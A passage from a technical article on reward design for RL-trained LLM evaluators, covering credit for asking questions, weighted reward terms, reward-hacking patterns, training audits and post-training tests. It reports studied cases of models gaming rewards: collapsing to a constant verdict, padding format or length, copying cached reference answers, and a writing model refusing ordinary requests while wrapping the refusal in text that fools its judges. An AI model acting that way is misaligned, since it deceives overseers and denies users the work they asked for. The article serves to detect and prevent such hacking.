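Finding the right amount of credit is difficult. On a dosing task with only six possible questions, Murphy and Saenz varied $\lambda$, with one run per setting:

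| Information credit ($\lambda$) | Questions | Stopped after one question | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the credit for this is 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. At 0.2 the credit is 0.066, so asking raises the reward even when the answer can't change the decision. Murphy and Saenz describe 0.1 as the best-calibrated setting because the best policy asks 2.77 questions on average. But if 62% of attempts stopped after one question, the others must have asked more than five on average, so the average combines attempts that asked too few questions with attempts that asked too many. The value was also lower than without the credit.

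Updating the agent separately for asking and deciding comes closest to giving each step its own advantage. However, the resulting agent asked too many questions, and its early lead on the two high-risk cases had disappeared by the end of training. Separating the credit for the two steps doesn't help if the reward for gathering evidence is too high.

### What carries over to evaluators

Early stopping probably carries over best to evaluator agents, because it depends on the structure of the task and not on medicine. If an evaluator gives the same verdict in every rollout, the verdict reward cancels out, and a penalty on checks will teach it to run fewer of them. VeriCUA also penalizes probing, but its algorithm compares different desktops, so the verdict reward doesn't cancel in the same way. For a GRPO-trained evaluator, it would be safer to penalize only repeated checks, or to cap the number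 of checks and leave out the penalty.

The warning about learned step scores should also apply to evaluators. An evaluator rewarded for reasoning that another model scores highly can learn to produce whatever raises that score, just as the maths agent did. The risk may be even greater for evaluators, since fluent explanations are a normal part of an evaluation and won't look suspicious.

The large gain on SWE-Gym probably doesn't carry over to a pass/fail verdict, because the coding agent almost never succeeded, while an evaluator that guesses is right about half the time on balanced reports. Partial credit matters more when the evaluator has several outputs. If the constructed evaluator gets each of two scores exactly right 30% of the time and the verdict right 70% of the time, all independently, it gets all three right about 6% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward would then be almost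 as sparse as the coding agent's.

VeriGate's rule needs the most adjustment, because it treats the outcome as trustworthy whenever rollouts in a group have different outcomes. That is reasonable in maths, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number, but lucky guesses are common when there are only two possible verdicts. In a group with four right and four wrong verdicts, it may be that no rollout read the figures, and ordinary GRPO would still reinforce whatever the lucky ones did. This is some reason to use step feedback in mixed groups too when training an evaluator, for example to favour right verdicts that rest on a relevant check.

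When every verdict in a group contradicts the label, the label itself may be wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives the true verdict on 90% of reports, always answers the same way on a given report, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Its verdicts will all contradict the label on 14% of reports, 9.5% because the evaluator is wrong and 4.5% because the label is. Almost a third of the groups that open VeriGate's gate would then come from bad labels, and a step reward that measures progress towards the reference verdict would train the evaluator to agree with those labels.

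Planted faults give evaluators one advantage over many acting agents, because a step label can record a fact instead of an opinion. The closest of these experiments to that situation is TextWorld, where the game's own reward function supplied the intermediate rewards. PPO's results there were mixed, and quests in a simple game are very different from evaluating reports, so the value of good step labels for an evaluator remains uncertain.

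### A procedure for choosing

These considerations suggest an order in which to decide. The thresholds are rules of thumb, because no experiment here varies them.

1. **Measure the initial success rate.** Before any reinforcement learning, run the evaluator eight times on each of a few hundred training reports. If at least a quarter of the groups contain both right and wrong verdicts, a final score has enough to work with. If most groups are entirely right, the evaluator needs harder reports. If most are entirely wrong, a person should read a sample and correct any bad labels. If the evaluator never opens the decisive file in that sample, it needs supervised examples first. Murphy and Saenz found that an agent whose examples included no emergencies never chose emergency treatment, which left reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce.

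2. **Count the steps.** For evaluations of up to about five tool calls, start with a final score, and make it graded if the evaluator returns several fields. Beyond about twenty calls, or when many small findings add up to the verdict, better credit for individual steps is worth testing.

3. **Check the step labels.** Have a person grade about 200 steps, half of them from evaluations that ended in the wrong verdict, and compare the grades with the automatic labels. Labels based on planted faults can apply to every group. If the labels come from another model's opinion, use them only where the verdicts are all wrong and the reference label has survived a second look, and leave the tokens of the verdict out of that update. If the labels are unreliable on failed evaluations, don't use them, because that is where they would have the most influence.

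4. **Find out what the algorithm does with a step reward.** Plain GRPO adds the rewards up, so a designer who can't change it should write a graded terminal reward and choose the trade-offs openly. Step labels become useful once each step has its own advantage. A team that can afford a second large model can also try PPO with a final score before paying for any step labels.

If 40% of the groups are mixed and a typical evaluation takes three checks, training for the hypothetical business-report evaluator should start with a graded final score and no penalty for checks. An evaluator that reads 200-step logs of another agent's work is better suited to step rewards, provided the designer can plant errors at known steps in the logs. If the only available step labels are another model's judgments, I would still start with the final score.

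## How an evaluator games the easiest term, and how to detect it

A reward can rise while the evaluator's judgment gets worse, even when it arrives only once, at the end. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this possibility an exact form. A policy $\pi$ is a model's whole way of behaving, including how often it does each thing. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns in training and $J_2(\pi)$ its average on the true objective. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

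$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the reward and makes the evaluator worse. A reward is hackable if such a move is possible, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from a guarantee that training will make the move.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Rewarding the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning it earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Rewarding the attic and bedroom is safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because then no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot can act at random, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen nine times in ten earns nothing and is worth 0.9.

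Language models act at random in this sense, so the general result applies to them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, two non-constant reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically. The proof relies on linearity. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and two different weighted sums always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

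*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition is too restrictive if almost every reward fails it. It also calls for a threshold on the true objective, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises the resulting alternative, under which a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than a reference policy. For an evaluator, the natural reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Neither definition covers the milder case in which the reward rises while agreement stays flat, but a designer should worry about that case too.

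### Why weighted sums are exposed

Suppose the designer of the constructed business-report evaluator cares only about the verdict. The two score terms have weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and the verdict term has a weight of 0.3. Losing 10 percentage points of verdict agreement lowers the reward by 0.03, but gaining 0.05 on each score term raises it by 0.035. The total reward therefore rises by 0.005 even though the evaluator has become worse at the verdict.

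A dominant verdict weight makes this trade harder but still possible. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a right verdict always earns more than a wrong one on the same report, but over many reports the average reward can still rise while agreement falls. Losing 5 points of agreement lowers the reward by 0.03, and gaining 0.10 on each score adds 0.04. The trade is also possible with a verdict gate. If agreement falls from 80% to 75% while the average score term on correctly judged reports rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the gated reward rises from 0.63 to 0.70.

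Such a trade needs a reason why better scores would cost agreement, and often there isn't one. The more common danger is a term that the evaluator can raise without judging at all. Training tends to find the habit that gains the most for the smallest change in behaviour. In a simplified model with one habit and one alternative, policy-gradient training changes the log-odds of the habit at a rate proportional to

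$$p(1-p)\,g$$

where $p$ is how often the model already shows the habit and $g$ is the reward it adds. A habit present in 20% of rollouts that adds 0.1 grows about three times as fast as one present in 1% that adds 0.5. If the evaluator hardly ever recalculates a total but often writes tidy reviews, tidiness has a head start.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin found the same pattern in models trained against LLM judges (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026). They planted flawed answers in the starting models at known rates. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest starting frequency multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted flaw is often the only success in its group.

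### Five patterns in evaluators

| Pattern | Term that pays | Sign in the training logs | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | Verdict, when one class is more common | Recall on the rarer class falls towards zero | Equal class sizes, or class weights applied after normalisation | Documented in trained evaluators |
| Middling scores | Score terms under absolute or squared error | Scores bunch together while their reward rises | Wider spread of labels, or a reward for score differences | Inferred; one case in a judge with an optimised prompt |
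| Perfect format around a wrong verdict | Format | Format near its maximum, agreement flat | Gate, or supervised examples beforehand | Inferred; measured in other models |
| Long or staged reasoning | Length, discussion or reasoning terms | Length or stock phrases increase, agreement flat | Remove the bonus or penalise excess length | Harm from a length bonus documented; staging inferred |
| Scores fitted to a guessed verdict | Score terms, or a term for consistency | Scores hardly vary among reports with the same verdict | Scores before the verdict, both compared with reference labels | Inferred |

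The best-documented exploit is giving the same verdict every time. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge maths solutions as true or false, with a reward for matching the label. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the model soon tended to call everything false, which earns an average reward of about 0.75. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

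*RL Tango* (2025) reports the same collapse in a verifier that trains alongside the model it grades. Most of that model's solutions were wrong early in training, so the verifier quickly learned to reject them all. The verifier is unlikely to recover by itself, because once the verdict term is saturated, only the verifier's format term can still affect the update.

To correct the imbalance, *RL Tango* multiplies each normalised advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the class size. With three wrong solutions for every right one, each right solution counts 1.73 times as much as a wrong one, but the wrong ones together still have 1.73 times the influence of the right ones. This is a milder correction than equal sampling, which *SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses to stop its verifier from relying on label frequencies. *LaSeR* (2025) reweights the loss by class and reports less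 bias towards the majority class.

Overall agreement is a poor way to detect this failure, because it settles at the majority class's share, which can be high enough to seem acceptable. The failure is much easier to see in the recall for each class. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a baseline in which the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted fell to nearly zero, while the share of wrong answers that it rejected rose to nearly 100%.

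The closest case of gaming through middling scores comes from prompt optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that rewrote the prompt of a code-quality judge and kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, the software filled in a 3 for each missing one, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. An absolute-error reward would have risen from 0.76 to 0.77, even though the judge was no longer grading anything. An evaluator trained by reinforcement learning would have to learn to produce the 3s itself, which isn't hard.

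*DramaChain Bench* (2026) trains real judges with a reward close to the constructed one. The reward is the sum of an absolute-error score term, 0.2 times a format term and 0.3 times a term for attributing defects. Each score is an average over five bands, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a judge can move its score toward the middle by spreading probability across the bands. The training data include extra low-scoring items to broaden the range of labels, which reduces the reward a judge can get by always giving the same score near the top.

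Another fix is to reward the evaluator for getting the differences between scores right, because a constant score gets every real difference wrong. *RewardVerse* (2026) trained a video evaluator this way. Its range of scores widened, its average bias fell from +0.610 to +0.164, and the correlation of its scores with the reference rose from 0.240 to 0.505. The range also matters if the evaluator is later used to train another model. A proof in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) implies that GRPO can't train a model using an evaluator that always answers 3.

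The clearest measurement of format gaming comes from models that answer questions about charts. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model with a reward for format alone. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting value, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Accuracy increased by 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also checked the answer. No comparable experiment isolates the format term in an evaluator, although TIR-Judge's better results with a gate fit the same explanation.

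Chen and colleagues' small bonus for longer reasoning made JudgeLRM worse, even though hard reports do need more reasoning. Models can also grow wordier without a length bonus. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on rubric scores averaged 2,930 characters per answer. A version that trained only a small set of added weights averaged 1,058 and earned almost the same reward (0.295 versus 0.296). An explicit length penalty also kept answers short without lowering the reward. These models write answers rather than grade them, but a reward term for the quality of an evaluator's explanation would encourage the same growth in length.

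An evaluator can stage reasoning that looks like work but changes nothing. JudgePanel's bonus for changed votes could reward this, as could a bonus for empty checks. In one of Wahi's prompt-optimisation runs, the optimiser wrapped every explanation in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Fitting scores to a guessed verdict is harder to spot because the scores can look sensible. Suppose the constructed accuracy labels are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and a report passes at 3 or above. An evaluator decides on the verdict first, then writes 2 for every fail and 4 for every pass. When the verdict is right, it averages 0.85 on the accuracy term, slightly less than the 0.875 for an evaluator that is exact half the time and otherwise off by one. If 80% of its verdicts are right, it still averages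 0.77. A term that rewards consistency between scores and verdict would give this evaluator full reward.

Putting the scores before the verdict prevents the evaluator from simply choosing scores to fit a verdict it has already written, though it can still settle on a verdict earlier in its reasoning. The evidence on output order is limited. When Wahi moved the judge's rationale in front of its score, exact matches rose only from 23 to 28 of 54 code repositories (42.6% to 51.9%), and the original prompt had already produced 25. A consistency term can also use trusted labels in place of the evaluator's own scores. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a pairwise verdict only if it agrees with the reference scores of the two answers.

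### Three rewards for the same task

The main experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how a composite reward goes wrong in practice. They trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their three rewards add checks one after another:

- R1 looks only at whether the model refused. On a risky question, refusing earns +3 and answering −3. On a harmless one, refusing earns −1.5 and answering +1.5.
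- R2 shrinks those amounts and adds up to 3 points for words shared with a reference answer.
- R3 adds a reward for naming things in the image and a penalty for words found neither in the reference nor in a list of the image's contents.

All three also deduct 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for any response longer than five words. Under R1, the highest-scoring response to a harmless question is therefore any six-word sentence that isn't a refusal. It scores 1.54, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

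R1 also gives a higher average reward for refusing every question than for answering every question. Of the 649 training questions, 415 are harmless and 234 risky. Before the length terms are applied, a model that always refuses averages +0.12 and one that always answers averages −0.12, although most questions should be answered. A model that made the right decision every time would average 2.04, so constant refusal is an easy policy but not the best one.

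To measure the damage, a much larger model graded the outputs. Yao and colleagues report four figures:

- Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that the grader labels as hacking, such as needless refusals.
- Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share, counted only where the training reward prefers the trained model's output to the starting model's.
- Reward-Oracle Gap is the average change in quality from the starting model, on a scale of 0 to 10.
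- Worse Rate is the share of outputs that score lower than the starting model's.

| Reward Hacking Rate by model size | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under R1, quality fell by 0.98 points on the smallest model while the reward kept rising. The problem was less severe in larger models, but at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of outputs were still worse than before training. Under R2, average quality improved at every size, but 26.4% of the largest model's outputs got worse, which the average alone would not show.

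R3 has a higher hacking rate than R2 in every row. Naming one of the 19 or so things listed for a typical image earns about 0.17 and naming four earns 0.34, whether or not they matter to the question. Yao and colleagues conclude that unreliable checks do active harm. That may be right, but with 320 test questions, each gap between R2 and R3 is within about one and a half standard errors, so the conclusion depends on all four gaps being in the same direction. They also report that using a large model as R3's checker reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%, and they credit the better checker. But that test used chart questions, so the task changed along with the checker. The large model was also the final grader, which could make the result look better than it is.

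The claim that reinforcement learning "actively creates" failures needs similar caution. It is based on the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate exceeding the overall hacking rate in several settings. This shows that gains in reward concentrate on bad outputs, but the starting model may have failed on the same questions. Counting failures only on questions the starting model had handled properly would show whether training created them.

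GRPO alone offers limited protection against reward hacking. In a stress test that gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO.

### The case for extra terms

This doesn't mean a designer should reward only the verdict. R2 has more terms than R1 and caused less hacking at every size, although it also reduced the incentive to refuse, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the added term. Removing the score terms lowered JudgeLRM's agreement, and removing any one of the three terms tested in JudgePanel's ablations made it perform worse.

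Whitehouse and colleagues offer a mild counterexample. Their pairwise J1 evaluators did about equally well whether they returned only a verdict, only scores or both. The scores neither improved nor harmed the verdicts, but they have other uses, such as ranking several answers.

Reward terms seem to help when the evaluator can earn them only by examining the output it is grading. An accuracy score under a strict rule meets this condition, since the evidence that determines the score usually bears on the verdict too, but an evaluator can earn a format term or a keyword count without examining the output. This is a plausible reading of a handful of experiments, few of them with repeated runs, so each new reward still needs its own check.

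### An audit during training

The designer can start checking before any training by scoring policies that do no judging. These include the best constant answer, answers drawn at random from the label frequencies, a perfectly formatted template with filler reasoning, and a rule that uses only surface features, such as the report's length and whether it has a table. This test would reveal the constructed reward's 0.70 for "3, 3, pass" and R1's preference for refusing everything. If one of these policies scores close to a competent evaluator, the reward needs changing before training starts. The designer should also run unreadable output through the same software, in case the parser fills in default scores as Wahi's did.

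During training, each reward term needs its own curve, alongside curves for recall on each class, the spread of scores across all reports, the spread among reports with the same verdict, and the length of the reasoning. A rise in one term with no change in these other measures is a reason to look closer. Length is harder to interpret, because an evaluator that has started to check figures will also write more. If the extra text appears equally on reports it gets right and reports it gets wrong, it probably isn't improving accuracy much.

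Agreement on held-out labels is the most important curve to track. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), for example, measures accuracy on 200 held-out maths problems every 5 to 10 steps while a model trains against a judge. The judge accepts more and more answers while accuracy stays flat or falls. With 200 reports, an agreement of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so small changes could be noise. Comparing verdicts on the same reports makes real changes easier to detect. If 18 verdicts change from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, the net gain of 6 points is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with only about 1.4 if the two results are treated as separate samples.

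The held-out reports must also not be used to choose weights or prompts. One of Wahi's judge prompts matched 80% of the labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it and 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of that set, as the description suggests, the prompt matched about 41% of the labels on the other 39.

When total reward rises but held-out agreement doesn't, the designer can remove one term at a time to find the cause. A full run for each term takes a lot of compute, so the designer can instead resume from a saved checkpoint with one weight set to zero and compare agreement after 50 or 100 steps, ideally with two random seeds. To get a preview with less compute, the designer can recompute the advantages of saved rollouts without the term and count how many wrong verdicts had a positive advantage only because of it. If the format term accounts for most of them, format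 should become a gate.

The last step is to read rollouts, which the designer can choose using the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate. For each held-out report, the designer compares the current evaluator with the starting one and picks out the cases where the reward rose but the verdict did not become right. This doesn't require a grading model because the verdicts can be checked against reference labels. The cases where the reward rose and a right verdict turned wrong are worth reading first.

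Reading a model's outputs can reveal what the training curves don't. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own rollouts. Late in training, it answered 0 to unrelated science questions and got full reward. Measuring accuracy would have exposed the failure, but the outputs were more useful because they showed that the model could still reason its way to the correct results, which it then replaced with 0 in the final line.

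An evaluator that can open files needs one more test, because it might find the reference labels. In Wahi's early runs, agents under evaluation found cached results, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 contract cases. In a clean environment they passed 68.1%. A faulty test case exposed the copying, because its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis could have produced. A designer can plant such cases by giving a few reports kept out of training labels that no competent evaluator would return, such as "1, 1, pass" for an excellent report. An evaluator that matches them has almost certainly seen the labels.

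## Testing the trained evaluator before relying on it

After training, the evaluator has a high reward and, if the audit went well, good agreement on held-out reports. Both numbers can look good even if the evaluator misses most of the reports it was built to catch, so they aren't enough to establish that it is fit for its job.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose the company tests the constructed business-report evaluator on 1,000 new reports, of which 100 contain a serious fault. A confusion matrix counts each combination of reference label and verdict:

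| Constructed test | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should pass | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Should fail | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The evaluator's verdict matches the label on 900 of the 1,000 reports, so agreement is 90%, the same as for an evaluator that passes everything. It passes 60 of the 100 faulty reports (false passes) and rejects 40 of the 900 good ones (false failures), so agreement is about 96% on good reports and 40% on faulty ones.

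If the company sends every passed report to a client, 6.5% of what it sends (60 of 920) will be faulty, compared with 10% without the evaluator. That is a small improvement for a system that also rejects 40 good reports.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a similar case in which two real judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained one. The first judge agreed with the labels 90% of the time but caught only 57% of the violations. The second agreed 85% of the time and caught 76%, but it wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs, compared with 69 for the first. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's agreement with the labels on violations and on acceptable outputs. By this measure the second judge scores 0.81 and the first 0.75. The constructed evaluator scores 0.68, and an evaluator that passes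 everything scores 0.5.

They recommend it for comparing models. Suppose a writing model produces faulty reports at a rate $x$. If the evaluator fails a share $d$ of faulty reports and a share $a$ of good ones, the fault rate it measures is

$$y = d\,x + a\,(1-x)$$

The measured difference between two writing models is therefore the true difference multiplied by $d - a$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the constructed evaluator this factor is 0.36, so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 3.6 points. The formula assumes that $d$ and $a$ are the same for both models, which is wrong if one of them makes subtler mistakes.

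Balanced accuracy also leaves out sampling noise. The second judge's measured rates are noisier because it flags more outputs. At a violation rate of about 8%, detecting a small difference between models would take almost the same number of outputs with either judge, despite the gap in their balanced accuracy.

The test should also report the direction of the evaluator's errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, which is 60% for the constructed evaluator. For some judges the share is much higher. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one judge missed about 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this to about five. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading many of the worst outputs, so a test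 that drops missing verdicts can leave out the cases the evaluator is meant to catch.

### Swapped orders and repeated runs

If an evaluator compares two outputs, the designer should run every pair in both orders and count a pair as correct only if the verdict is right both times. J1's consistency reward applied the same standard during training. For the business-report evaluator, an equivalent test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the criteria in its prompt.

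*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* defines the switch rate as the share of verdicts that flip after one such change. It compares 60 judge designs, which combine different models, prompts and levels of reasoning effort, on 600 answers. Every judge was given the correct answer, yet all 60 agreed on only 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. Average agreement can hide these flips, because two versions of an evaluator that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on up to 20% of reports.

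Repeating the same test measures how much the evaluator's verdicts vary at random. Suppose one evaluator has a 90% chance of being right on every report, while another is always right on 90% of reports and always wrong on the rest. Both have 90% agreement. Two runs of the first evaluator disagree on 18% of reports, and a majority vote over three runs raises its agreement to 97%. The second gives the same verdicts on every run, so voting doesn't help it. Repeatability therefore shows whether extra runs could fix the errors, but a perfectly repeatable evaluator may still make the same errors each time.

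### Checking stated confidence

An evaluator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should match their labels. To test this, the designer groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that match their labels. A verdict reward of 0 or 1 doesn't train stated confidence, so a well-trained evaluator can still be badly calibrated.

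In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared ways of getting a probability from a GPT-5 judge that chose between two answers. Asking for the probability directly gave an average gap of 0.12 between stated and observed rates. Using the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens gave a gap of 0.27. Even with the better method, a stated 80% could easily correspond to an observed rate of 70% or 90%.

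Suppose the company has a person review every verdict given with less than 90% confidence. If verdicts above that threshold are right only 75% of the time, the company releases many more mistakes than it expected. Rescaling the probabilities on a separate labelled set can correct this overconfidence. It won't help the evaluator choose between reports, because it keeps them in the same order. When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges this way, their correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but their choices got no better.

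### Filtering, ranking and training

An evaluator that scores every report one point too low has a perfect correlation with the labels and matches none of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges, likewise found that high correlation didn't guarantee top-tier agreement with people. This error does no harm when the company uses the scores to pick the best of several drafts, but it does when a score below 3 blocks a report.

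Correlation can also overstate how well an evaluator picks the best draft. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but choosing the top-scored answer captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over a random pick. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge whose scores reflect this difference has a higher correlation, even if it can't identify the best of the four answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs were tied.

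Asking the judge to compare two answers directly broke most ties. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% for scoring each answer separately. But in a stricter test that had four answers and counted the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

The choice of test cases can matter even more. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured improvement from 21.0% to 67.2%, with the same judge. The constructed evaluator should therefore be tested on drafts as close to each other in quality as the ones it will choose between.

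*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, sets out how the demands differ when an evaluator's output feeds into training:

- If there are plenty of candidates, filtering them for training examples mainly requires few false passes. Rejecting some good examples is acceptable.
- If there are few candidates, false failures matter as well, because a strict filter may leave too little to train on.
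- Reinforcement learning requires the right order across the whole range and enough difference between scores.

The Qwen Team tested four evaluators on 104 tasks in which coding agents had written whole software projects from a description. Each task had up to four attempts, and each attempt's reference score was its result on the project's original test suite. The last two columns cover only the attempts that each evaluator passed by giving them a score of at least 8.

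| Evaluator | Picked the best attempt | Kendall's tau | Average reference score of attempts kept | Attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 | 118 |

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs the evaluator orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, a tau of 0.579 means the evaluator orders about 79% of pairs correctly. Qwen 3.7 Plus was less dependable than it appears from its row, because its rate of picking the best attempt varied by about 10 points in either direction between runs.

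The Qwen Team concludes that a better ranker isn't always a better filter, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at ranking attempts but kept slightly better ones than Qwen 3.7 Plus. The principle is sound, but this result is weak evidence for it. The average reference scores of the attempts the two models kept differ by 0.016, and if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.026. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the better attempts when the passing mark was 9 or 10.

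In a separate experiment, the team trained a small model on about 9,100 examples that an evaluator had approved. The model scored 23.5 on a coding benchmark, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 examples without filtering gave a score of 24.8, so the evaluator was useful mainly for saving computation.

### When the graded model misleads the evaluator

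An evaluator that supplies another model's reward needs a harder test, because that model will learn to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with a "gold-standard" judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some directly and others after reasoning. They trained the reasoning judges first on the gold judge's reasoning, then using GRPO with a squared-error reward.

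Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a writing model, and the gold judge scored that model's answers to 1,000 new prompts. With judges that didn't reason, the training reward climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With judges that reasoned, the gold score rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

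The outputs were bad, even though that result looks like a success for reasoning. One writing model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround the refusal with text that led the judges to rate it as correct. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy, but it still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the model's creative writing scored 89.6%, above several far stronger models.

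Ordinary agreement tests gave little warning. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Writing model's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell late in training |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.94 | Became very high |
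| 4 billion, reasoning learned only through GRPO | 85.10 | Never became high |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost the same agreement but led to very different gold scores, possibly because one had imitated the gold judge's reasoning and so misjudged the same text. A gold judge is therefore only useful if its mistakes differ from those of the evaluator under test. For the final test, it is safer to use people, or checks that run code and recalculate figures.

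An evaluator that did not game its own reward in training and grades ordinary reports well can still be misled by unusual outputs that another model found by trial and error. The remedy is to add such outputs to the evaluator's training set with correct labels, or to let it check the facts itself. This failure differs from reward gaming by the evaluator, which happens only during its training and usually shows up on ordinary held-out reports.

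The direct test is to train a writing model against the frozen evaluator and have people grade the results. VeriCUA did something similar, checking its Judge's agreement while the Judge rewarded another agent. A test that takes less compute is to have a writing model produce 64 reports for each task and have a person grade the one the evaluator scores highest. If 2% of reports contain a trick that always earns the top score, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four of them, but 73% of the sets of 64 will contain at least one. If the evaluator's top scores keep rising as the sets get larger but the person's grades don't, the evaluator is rewarding something other than quality.

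### New tasks and newer writing models

An evaluator can become less accurate when the writing model improves, even if that model never trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer from older, weaker models. On competition-style maths problems, every judge did worse when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

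The retrained judges did almost as well on the older answers as before, and some improved. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked almost as well as training from scratch. These judges were trained on examples and preferences, not with reinforcement learning, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an evaluator trained with GRPO.

Nearly all the judges also did better on fresh answers to questions from their training set than on questions they had never seen. If the constructed evaluator's test set contains new summaries of the same sales spreadsheets it trained on, the result will overstate how well it performs on new spreadsheets. Some tests should use spreadsheets, report types and writing models that were absent from training, with a separate result for each.

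### Tuning on a small set

Wahi reports that exact-match agreement fell from 80% on 15 code directories to 51.9% on 54, which shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. Eighty percent of 15 is 12 matches, and the 95% interval around it runs from about 55% to 93%, before accounting for any tuning. Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the score. If six prompts each matched 52% of labels in the long run, the best of them on 15 random cases would average about 68% by luck.

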